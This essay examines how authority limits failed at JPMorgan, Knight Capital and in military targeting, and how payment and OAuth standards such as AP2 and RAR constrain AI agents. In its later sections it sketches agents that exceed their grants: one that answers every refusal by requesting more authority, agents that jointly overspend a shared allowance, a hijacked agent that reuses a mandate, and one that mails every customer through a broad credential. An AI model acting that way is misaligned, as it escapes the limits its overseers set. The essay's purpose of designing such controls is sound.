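*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank exceeded its overall value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in January 2012, largely because of the Chief Investment Office's credit portfolio. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new VaR model that the office had developed itself. The office's VaR fell by about half, although its positions were no safer than before.

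JPMorgan's final January 2013 report on the losses described an error in a spreadsheet used for the new model. The spreadsheet calculated relative changes in rates by dividing each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 104, the correct result is 4/102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet would give 4/204, or 2.0%. The error probably halved the estimated volatility, though JPMorgan couldn't establish how much of the fall in VaR it caused.

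The VaR limit restricted money by capping the estimated daily loss. No limit applied specifically to the size of the credit portfolio, whose net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. There was therefore also little limit on how hard the position could become to reverse, since the bank couldn't sell such a large position quickly without pushing the price against itself. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

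The office did have other limits, including one on how much it could lose from a small change in the price of credit risk. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April. In February, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed it. Measuring more dimensions was not enough, because exceeding a threshold didn't automatically stop the traders from adding to their positions.

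### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs how this program failed on 1 August 2012.

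Knight was updating the program on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so new orders with the setting started it again. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which now kept sending orders indefinitely.

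The server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best price on the market. This check didn't apply to orders that customers had placed for the opening auction before the market opened, such as the 212. Even if it had, it wouldn't have limited how many orders went out. No check compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

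Knight also had a $2 million limit on gross positions in an account that held trades it couldn't match to a customer's order. Unlike Société Générale's limit, this one measured a suitable quantity. But exceeding it didn't stop the program from sending orders, and Knight's total unwanted position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees noticed a large position building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

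Of the three cases, this one is closest to an autonomous AI agent, because software was carrying out thousands of actions while people were still trying to understand the first ones. One attempted fix, removing the update from the seven servers that were working correctly, made the problem worse by starting the old function on those servers too.

Knight had enough time to disconnect the program during the forty-five minutes, but it had no clear guidance on when to do so, and its staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. A company should give somebody the authority to stop an AI agent before anyone knows what has gone wrong. It should also check that stopping the agent is safe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving records could leave them incomplete.

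The fault changed the prices that other investors paid or received, though they had no part in Knight's decisions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some investors gained and others lost, and none of Knight's limits measured these effects.

Knight's program is only partly comparable to an AI agent. It repeated one mistake, which a check for duplicate orders could have detected. An AI agent might notice that it had already completed an order, but it could also make a series of different mistakes that such a check would miss.

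### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. In effect, the rule is a grant of authority with several dimensions, and an order has to pass every check.

| Part of the rule | What the broker's controls must do | What this limits in a grant |
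|---|---|---|
| (c)(1)(i) | Block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for a customer or the whole firm | Total money |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Block orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Money per action, and repeated actions |
| (c)(2) | Block orders for securities that the customer or firm may not trade, and admit only approved users | Targets, and who may use the grant |

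These controls must check each order before it leaves the broker, because a completed trade is usually hard to cancel and selling the shares again can cost a great deal. The rule also generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

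A firm-wide threshold could have greatly reduced Knight's loss, but only if it measured the gross position rather than the net. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, a hypothetical gross threshold of $400 million would have stopped the orders in under three minutes. The same threshold on the net position might never have stopped them, because the purchases and sales largely cancelled out and left a net position of only $350 million.

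The threshold also has to include orders that haven't gone through yet. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups left these out. A purchasing agent could exceed its budget in the same way if the company counted only the invoices it had received and not the dozens of orders that suppliers hadn't yet answered.

The rule covers money and targets much better than the other two dimensions. It has no separate limit on how hard a position would be to reverse. The SEC intended the rule to protect other investors and the financial system, but its thresholds measure only the exposure of the broker and its customers. A well-funded broker could stay within its capital threshold and still disrupt trading in a small company's shares.

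Knight didn't follow the rule, although its staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff hadn't considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

### What the losses can't establish

Official inquiries tend to follow disasters, so they provide little evidence about how often a type of limit works. Reports of incidents with AI agents have much the same problem. If nine in ten trading desks had only net limits, about nine in ten disasters would occur at such desks even if the type of limit made no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would also need records from desks that never had a large loss. The Commission bancaire accepted that net limits can be suitable for monitoring market risk, which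 was their main purpose.

Each loss also had other causes. Kerviel lied to colleagues and forged seven emails, and his new manager had little experience of supervising traders. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blames poor judgment, execution and escalation in the Chief Investment Office. The office tolerated so many breaches that it might also have ignored a limit on the portfolio's size. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of Knight's software update could have averted the whole event. Either that check or an automatic threshold might have been enough, so the case doesn't show which a company should fund first.

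The inquiries have weaknesses. Société Générale's inspectors investigated their own employer and couldn't question the manager who, until January 2007, had supervised Kerviel. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The cases can still disprove the claim that a tight limit on one quantity keeps the others small, because that takes only one counterexample. At Société Générale, the gap between the limited quantity and one that was not limited was tens of billions of euros.

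Smaller failures could be better evidence of how often limits fail if firms recorded them consistently. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system responsible but didn't check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

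## How rules of engagement divide authority to use force

Armed forces usually worry less about spending than about where their members go, what they attack and who else gets hurt. Rules of engagement are orders that set limits on these things. A force's mission comes from a separate order. Some countries treat rules of engagement as guidance, while others treat them as binding commands.

Armed forces generally keep the rules of engagement for real operations secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) therefore provides an unclassified model that any country can adapt for exercises or operations. It explains in detail how such rules work, but not what any particular force was allowed to do.

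### Choosing measures from a menu

The handbook sorts possible measures into numbered series, each with lettered options. Drafters pick the options that suit the mission and fill in the blanks, such as a distance or a type of ship. Each series also has spare letters for unforeseen measures.

| Series | Subject | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Self-defence of a unit | 11C permits force, including deadly force, to defend named groups |
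| 31 | Target identification | 31A requires the force to identify a target by sight |
| 42 | Property | 42N prohibits destroying specified property |
| 50 | Geographic position | 50B prohibits going closer than a set distance to an area |
| 60 | Warnings | 60C permits certain warnings to certain people or vessels |
| 70 | Carrying weapons | 70E permits weapons except in a named place |
| 141 | Satellites | 141C permits disabling certain satellites for a set time |

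These limits are separate, so a warship with permission to fire warning shots can't enter another country's waters just because it has fired very few. The satellite series also covers reversibility more directly than most company authority matrices do, because a drafter can permit disabling a satellite for an hour but still prohibit destroying it.

Every set of rules must include measures on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protecting others, warnings and carrying weapons, even if those measures are prohibitions. Rules for an armed conflict must also cover military targets and neutral countries. Target identification isn't compulsory, but the handbook advises drafters to consider it alongside the rules on attacking targets.

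If the rules don't mention an action, commanders must assume they have no authority to take it. The exceptions are self-defence and ordinary rights of navigation and overflight.

### Requesting, granting and withholding authority

A commander who needs more authority sends a formal request, which must explain why the measure is necessary and what would happen without it. In the handbook's example, the commander of a fictional naval force enforcing United Nations sanctions asks for permission to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and to enter a neighbouring country's waters to disrupt smuggling.

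Headquarters grants the first request but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. The commander then passes the new measure to the ships. Commanders may add restrictions or withhold a measure, but they can't authorise more than they have received. The same attenuation rule applies when AI agents delegate work.

Each message lists every measure in force, so a commander only has to keep the latest one. This repetition helps in the handbook's sample reply, where the opening paragraph mistakenly grants measure 20C, which the force already had, but the list below it gives the full text of the correct measure, 20D.

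A higher commander can also retain a measure. In the example, the rules permit firing to disable a ship, but only after the operation's commander activates that measure. Boarding a suspect ship that doesn't cooperate requires activation from one level higher. The activation can cover a single case or a set period, area or mission.

### Why self-defence has its own rules

A soldier under fire can't wait for headquarters to answer a request, and most countries regard self-defence as a right that exists whatever the mission. The handbook's model pocket cards for soldiers therefore begin by stating that the rules don't limit self-defence. Countries disagree about the details, and some let commanders restrict even an individual's right to it.

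The right applies only when there is an attack or an imminent threat of one, and the force used must be necessary and proportionate. Soldiers should give a warning and try less harmful options first if they have time. Only the highest levels of government can decide to use force in defence of a whole nation.

Commanders sometimes impose stricter limits on civilian harm than the law requires, for example by banning any attack likely to hurt a child. These stricter limits generally don't apply in self-defence, so much depends on whether the threat is real. The handbook lists possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon or preparing to lay mines, but states that no checklist can settle the question.

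### Estimating harm to bystanders

Collateral damage is unintended or incidental harm to people or objects that aren't lawful military targets. The US armed forces estimate it before an attack, using a method set out in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009). It has five questions:

1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
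3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the analysts who estimate collateral damage are not primarily responsible for positive identification.

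The estimate has up to five levels. At level 1, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and check it for civilians or civilian objects. If there are none, the estimate is low. Otherwise, they try to shrink the area, at level 2 by choosing more exact aiming points and a guided weapon, and at level 3 by choosing a suitable weapon and fuse. At level 4, they mainly assess blast damage to buildings, assuming civilians have taken cover indoors, and may also consider the direction of the attack.

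Analysts estimate casualties only at level 5, by multiplying the affected area by its population density and a casualty factor. Suppose the hazard area covers 600 square metres of a market, with 10 people per 100 square metres by day and a casualty factor of 0.25. The estimate is 6 × 10 × 0.25 = 15 casualties. At night, with one person per 100 square metres, it would be 1.5. An outdated density table could therefore change the estimate as much as a different bomb would.

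Commands also keep no-strike lists of places that forces normally may not attack. The 2009 briefing divides these places into two categories. The more sensitive one includes schools, hospitals, embassies and religious sites. The other covers places such as homes, markets and power stations, and any building whose function is unknown. A building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A separate list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only in certain ways.

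Approval depends on both the damage estimate and the type of target. Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, a target is sensitive if the expected casualties are too high, if the blast could cross a border, or if damage to a canal could cause an environmental hazard. A target can therefore be sensitive even when the casualty estimate is low. In 2009, sensitive targets needed approval from the president or the secretary of defense.

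The method explicitly assumes that weapons work as designed and excludes unknown people passing through, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also excludes unknown delivery errors, last-minute changes of tactics and secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off a hidden weapons store. An approver who sees only the word "low" could easily forget these limits.

The estimate isn't meant to block an attack automatically either. US commanders shouldn't use it as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), also presents its method as an aid to decisions, not a restriction on them.

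### Numerical casualty limits

For years the United States also set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of civilians a strike could be expected to kill before someone more senior had to approve it. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the idea came from a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Central Command, which ran the war, then wanted numbers agreed in advance so that commanders wouldn't have to argue each case with lawyers.

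The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Military Times (2016) described a zero-value target as one that forces could hit with no chance of killing civilians.

Like a company's approval threshold, the cut-off determined who had to approve a strike. It didn't limit how many people could die in a strike or, because it applied to each strike separately, in total. During the war against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes asked the head of Central Command for permission to go up to 15 deaths and recalled getting it "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and it could mean either that the commander approved every request or that Gersten asked only when the case was strong.

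The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed and argued that civilians fared better when the cut-off was low. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought that a cut-off of zero prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Neither man gave figures to support his view.

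Marc Garlasco, who used to select targets for the Pentagon, had a more basic objection: the military rarely compared its estimates with the actual number of deaths. Planners had used old census data for Iraq in 2003. Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA also reported differences between predicted and actual harm, and said the Pentagon needed statistics on them to calibrate its tools. JPMorgan's limit on estimated losses had a similar weakness, because a faulty model could make a dangerous position look safe.

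The edition of the instruction that removed the cut-offs is classified. Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* describes a later Pentagon instruction on preventing and responding to civilian harm. The rules for particular operations are usually secret, so some current operations may still use a numerical cut-off despite the change in doctrine.

### When the target is wrong

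A damage estimate includes people near a target, but not civilians mistaken for the target. Suppose a commander is 90% sure that the four people in a car are attackers, and the street is empty, so the estimate is zero civilian casualties. If there is a 10% chance that all four are civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A smaller bomb would reduce the risk to anyone nearby, but it wouldn't change this number if it still destroyed the car.

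The Sanremo handbook's targeting checklist has the same gap. It includes a step for deciding whether the target contributes to the enemy's military action, but no separate step for confirming that the object at the map reference is the one described. If planners expect no collateral damage, they skip five of the remaining questions and go to the last step, which permits the attack as long as they keep monitoring the situation.

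On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. At a briefing the next day, broadcast by CNN (2021), a general called it a self-defence strike on a vehicle "known to be" an imminent threat from ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, and said it had hit its target. The strike had hit the intended car, but nearly three weeks later the Pentagon admitted that only civilians had died, as Associated Press' *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike* (2021) reported.

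The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law, according to Kaufman and Liebermann in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. US forces had watched the driver for eight hours, but long surveillance is little help if the people watching interpret everything they see as support for what they already believe.

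An official told the Associated Press that the review had found failures in identifying and confirming the target, despite sensible measures to prevent civilian deaths (carried by TribLive). The Intercept (2021) described a one-page summary of the findings, but the full review is classified, so outsiders can't check which observations misled the force or who had doubts.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 seems to have had a different cause. It killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), though counts differ. US forces were attacking a neighbouring military base that had once included the school building. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials may have mistaken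 the school for an arms depot.

Schools belong in the most sensitive no-strike category, but a list can protect a school only if its entry is up to date. If a database still shows the building as part of a base, a damage estimate may count the people inside as part of the target. To prevent this, the 2015 instruction required staff to record protected sites within a base separately and to assume they are still protected unless someone confirms otherwise. That rule doesn't help if nobody knows the building has become a school.

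Under the same instruction, images used for a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. However, a footnote explains that this limit doesn't set a schedule for updating the intelligence database. Planners could therefore have a recent picture of a building but a very old record of its purpose.

Three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the system detected the risk but didn't stop the strike, much as traders at Société Générale kept trading after breaching their limits.

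The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither formally released its findings on Minab nor directly accepted blame. These accounts of the cause therefore rest largely on unnamed sources.

A strike on a correctly identified target can still kill civilians. In March 2017, a US bomb killed two Islamic State snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq, but also set off explosives that the group had planted. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the damage assessment missed both the civilians and the explosives. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if he had known the civilians were there, Defense Daily reports.

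The US Law of War Manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, as Lawfare explains. The 2016 version said there was no such legal presumption, according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The presumption helps when commanders have no information, but much less when they have a definite, outdated record, as they apparently did at Minab.

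### Which devices suit software agents

The compulsory series would be easy to adapt to AI agents. A company could refuse to start an agent until someone had filled in entries for money, targets, reversibility and affected parties, even if only with "none permitted". A purchasing agent whose only limit was $500 an order could not start, because three of its four entries would be blank.

Retained measures suit software even better, since an agent's tool for deleting records could stay switched off until a named manager activated it for one list of suppliers and for one hour. Each change to the grant should also come with the complete current rules, because a language model that has to combine several partial updates might follow an outdated rule.

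A company should also make identification a separate check. Before the purchasing agent deletes a supplier marked "inactive", a program could look for recent invoices in the accounting system. The check should use a different source from the one that prompted the deletion. If the data is old, the program should block the deletion rather than show a warning that staff can dismiss. The company could also list systems that the agent may never touch, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

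The method for estimating damage is harder to transfer to AI agents, because harm from software doesn't spread evenly outward from one point. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction had no standard method for cyber operations but suggested asking the same five questions. It noted that a thousand miles may matter less than the number of links to the next system or how similar the two systems' code is. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be to list every program that uses a supplier's record before deleting the record.

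Judging whether harm would be excessive depends much more on people. The law of war gives commanders a standard but no formula. They learn to apply it through training, and may face legal consequences if they get it badly wrong. Soldiers also know that they may not attack someone who has surrendered, even if the day's rules don't mention it. A language model may contain extensive legal knowledge, but a company can't count on it to apply an unwritten rule every time. The written grant therefore has to include more of what a trained person would already understand.

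Self-defence transfers worst to AI agents, because a purchasing agent, for example, has no life to protect and can usually wait for an answer. The case for acting without approval is stronger for a security agent, since an attack on a company's computers can spread in seconds. As with other emergency powers, the agent should be able to take only steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. Otherwise, anyone who could make it appear that an attack was under way could free the agent from its other limits.

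## How current standards limit what AI agents may spend and reach

Technical standards largely determine which parts of a grant of authority software can enforce, because they define the formats in which limits are written. A payment system handling an AI agent's request can apply only the limits written in a format it can read. It cannot work out what a vague instruction means the way a person often can.

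### From access scopes to structured requests

Many online services control access with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. Once the user agrees, a server issues a token, which the app sends with each later request. The token carries one or more scopes, usually short labels such as "read profile" or "send mail". Many agents now use OAuth too, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, relies on it for authorisation.

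*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9396, lets an app send a structured request for permissions that a scope can't express, such as transferring €45 to one merchant. In the main example, the app asks to pay €123.50 to Merchant A's bank account and lists three actions: starting the payment, checking its status and cancelling it. Permission to cancel is the closest this example comes to reversibility, but the bank may already have sent the money when the app asks to cancel.

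Each entry in a structured request covers every combination of the values in its fields. If an app asks in one entry to read and write contacts and photos, it gets all four combinations. If it needs only to read contacts and write photos, it has to send two entries, which keeps it from changing the contacts. A company could easily get this wrong. If it wants its purchasing agent to read supplier records and delete old drafts, one entry listing both actions and both kinds of data would also let the agent delete supplier records.

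A draft standard, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), would let a service that refuses an app's request specify what the app's token lacks. The service could also include a ready-made request for the missing permission. This is convenient, but an agent that always sent that request would respond to every refusal by asking for more authority.

Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should first look for another way to do the job within its current grant. In their example, an agent writing a report could either process approved records locally or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Even if the agent gets only the permissions the second plan needs, it has more access than the report requires.

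### A payment mandate, field by field

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 uses signed grants called mandates. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an open mandate, which sets limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. The companies involved then use ordinary code, not a language model, to compare the two mandates.

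Each purchase needs two mandates. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. Payment companies check the Payment Mandate, which covers what the agent may pay. The table combines the main fields of a sample grant for buying sneakers, drawn from AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| Field | Sample value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
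| Amount range | $0 to $200 | Money |
| Allowed payees | Demo Merchant | Targets |
| Line items | One pair of limited-edition sneakers, women's size 9 | Targets |
| Reference | A code calculated from the open Checkout Mandate | Which purchase the payment is for |
| Agent key | The agent's public key | Who may use the grant |
| Issue and expiry times | One hour apart | Duration |

The agent in the sample buys the sneakers for $199. The grant limits money and targets quite precisely, but it has no field for reversibility or affected parties. The merchant's checkout data include the words "30-day returns", but AP2 defines no limit that would require the purchase to be returnable. The agent could buy the same sneakers at the same price with no right to return them and still stay within the grant.

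The lack of a limit on affected parties hardly matters when an agent buys sneakers. It would matter more if a company authorised an agent to make payments of up to $200 to a marketing firm. The payment companies could check the amount and the payee without knowing whether the money would pay for messages to ten customers or 40,000.

AP2 allows anyone to define a new kind of limit, such as a minimum return period. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. This is sensible because the purchase stops instead of going ahead without the limit, but a new limit would block most purchases until merchants adopted it. Merchants check the Checkout Mandate, so the seller would decide whether its own return policy met the limit, though the seller's signed checkout data could help the buyer in a dispute.

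The documentation is inconsistent about units. Its rules for the amount range require whole cents, so the sample's maximum of 20000 means $200. But another example of the same field has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read the 20000 as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000. The documentation names a currency for the total budget on repeated payments but doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents.

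### Spending sessions and running totals

Other payment systems express similar limits with fewer fields. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* shows a token that lets one seller collect up to $10 within 24 hours and records how much has been collected. The sample in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also specifies a single checkout session and marks the allowance as one-time. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry. The token doesn't determine whether the buyer can get a refund, which is left to the merchant and the merchant's payment provider.

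According to Forkast's *Machine Payments Protocol*, the protocol of that name (MPP) launched in March 2026 with support from Stripe and Visa. It gives an agent a spending limit in advance for a session of many small payments, such as charges for hundreds of database searches. The agent can spend up to that limit until the session expires. In an example from MPP's *Managing agent spend*, an agent can pay one recipient up to 10 OUSD, a digital currency, each day for seven days, or about 70 OUSD in total.

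Adding a payee to a grant can also increase how much the agent can spend. Suppose an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $500 a month, for a total of $1,500. Adding a fourth supplier raises the total to $2,000, even though the limit per supplier stays the same. Dakota, a payment provider, therefore accepts a new payee only if the grant also has a ceiling on the total amount or on the number of payments in a period. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

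### Recording a chain and narrowing it

When one agent passes authority to another, software can record the transfer, narrow the authority, or do both. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a shipping agent to book a courier and gives it a copy of its own token, and both agents sign a record of the transfer. The record helps an auditor see how the shipping agent got its authority and assign responsibility, but the shipping agent can still order from any supplier because the copied token carries the same authority.

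Attenuation instead limits what the purchasing agent can pass on, and some tokens enforce it mathematically. Zhou and Zhang mention a system that uses Macaroons, tokens that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. The service that issues the token signs it with a secret key. When the purchasing agent adds the restriction "courier bookings only", its software calculates a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, and passes on only the new signature. The shipping agent can't work backwards to the old one. The service can repeat the whole calculation from its secret key, so it would detect a missing restriction.

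This prevents authority from growing along the chain, but the chosen restriction may still be wrong. In some systems, a model chooses the scope by matching it to the task.

Software must also determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for spending limits of $200 and $500, but not for "read" and "write", because permission to write includes permission to read in some services and not in others. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no standard way to compare two requests, and leave each service to define its own. A company whose agents pass on authority over email, orders and supplier records may need three different comparison rules.

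*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes keeping grants in a live database of relationships instead of in tokens. A token's contents are fixed once issued, and a longer chain of delegations may need several nested tokens. With the database, an agent can open a file only if an unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a user who can open the file, and the agent has an active session that covers the file's folder. For example, if a user delegates to an agent for one hour, the next check fails once the hour ends or someone removes the agent's session from the folder's scope.

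Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a contract whose terms can include a place, a deadline or approval by several people. A grant can also limit how many times agents may pass it on. A limit of zero prevents the first agent from delegating, and a limit of one lets it delegate to a second agent, which can't delegate further.

The database can respond to changes that a fixed token would miss, but every check depends on a central system that all the agents can reach. The model also doesn't guarantee full attenuation. No agent can open a file that the original user couldn't, but the policy writer still has to define when one agent's scope is narrower than another's.

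Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one shopping agent could in principle delegate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this.

### When two agents share one allowance

Attenuation doesn't protect a limit that several agents share. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Neither has more authority than the first agent, so the chain passes every attenuation check, but the user ends up with two items if both agents buy one.

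Attenuation compares each agent's limit with the limit of the agent above it, so it does not enforce a shared allowance, which limits the agents' total spending. If a purchasing agent with $500 for a job starts ten other agents with $500 each, every individual limit is valid, but together the ten can spend $5,000.

Agents that share a count of what remains can still exceed the limit if software checks the count and updates it in separate steps. The table shows how this can happen when agents A and B try to buy the one permitted item at almost the same time.

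| Step | Separate check and update | Check and reservation in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the count and sees one item left | A reserves the item, leaving none |
| 2 | B checks the count and sees one item left | B tries to reserve an item and gets a refusal |
| 3 | A buys an item and sets the count to zero | A buys the item |
| 4 | B buys an item and sets the count to zero | B buys nothing |

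Zhou and Zhang solve this by making the check and the reservation a single indivisible step, so the program that keeps the count finishes with A before it responds to B. Banks and booking systems have long used this method. Agents complicate it because an agent that gets no reply to an order may try again in a different way, and the system might not recognise the second attempt as the same purchase. The item should therefore stay reserved until somebody knows whether the first order went through.

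A company could instead divide an allowance in advance, for example by giving two agents $250 each. This needs no shared count, but an agent that needs a $300 part can't buy it even if the other agent has spent nothing. It also doesn't work for a single item, which the company can't divide.

Reservations can also help with other dimensions. Before deleting a supplier's record, an agent could reserve the backup so that no other agent can delete it. To limit how many customers receive an email, the agents need a shared list of names as well as a count, because two agents might write to the same customer.

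AP2 has a similar weakness even with a single agent. An agent under an attacker's control could use one open mandate to approve several purchases at once. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

AP2's mandatory rule against reusing a mandate applies to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which is the part an attacker could take over. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If none of them did, and the merchant didn't notice the overlap, three $199 purchases could go through under a $200 mandate. AP2 claims that its checks strictly limit the worst financial outcome of a bad decision, but they limit total spending only if someone enforces the rule against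 reuse. It would be safer to require one of the payment companies to reserve the mandate before releasing any money.

### How a correct policy loses its limits

A company can write the right limits into a policy and still set up software that doesn't enforce them. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records the document and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential with general permission to send mail. If the agent tries to send a different document to Bob, the mail service sends it because the credential is valid, even though every component has followed its own rules.

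Zhou and Zhang give a formal condition for avoiding this. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow, and α translates this into the policy's terms. The controls preserve the policy's limits only if α(E(M(P))) is a subset of what P permits. In the example, P permits only sending the summary to Alice, but the credential permits sending anything to anyone, so it fails the condition. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the system is useful, since a mail service that refused to send anything would also meet it.

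The purchasing agent's grant could fail in the same way. Suppose the company allows the agent to email one customer about one late delivery, but the only available scope is "send mail". Translating the permission into that scope removes the limit on affected parties, so the agent can write to all 40,000 customers. The spending limit still applies because the ordering tool checks amounts separately.

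The company could put the missing limits in the credential, if the mail service can read them. Otherwise, it could place its own program between the agent and the mail service to check the recipient and the content. This works with existing services, but only if the agent has no other way to send mail.

Zhou and Zhang also propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool can access, who it can send the data to and the changes it can make. A program could compare this list with the grant before allowing the agent to use the tool. The list has to stay accurate because a tool's behavior can change while its name and inputs stay the same. If a translation tool started sending documents to an outside company, an old effect contract would not include this, and the agent would disclose the documents without the program detecting a violation.

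### Limits by dimension and by risk tier

Recent delegation frameworks mostly describe limits along several dimensions. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which adds to OAuth a token that identifies the agent as well as the user. According to Ibrahim and Li, the proposal relies on OAuth's usual scopes, which limit targets much more easily than they limit consequences.

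Google DeepMind's framework, by Tomašev and colleagues, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including its reversibility, cost and criticality. Cost covers only the expense of carrying out the task, such as computing and energy. A large purchase that takes little computing would therefore have a low cost, and would have to count as critical for the framework to reflect the amount spent.

The table shows which dimensions each approach covers explicitly. An empty cell means that a company would have to add its own rule.

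| Approach | Money | Targets | Reversibility | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Amount per payment and total budget | Payees and items | | |
| Authenticated delegation | | Resources within a scope | | |
| Ibrahim and Li | | Files and folders | | |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Running costs only | Data and tools a task needs | A characteristic of each task | |

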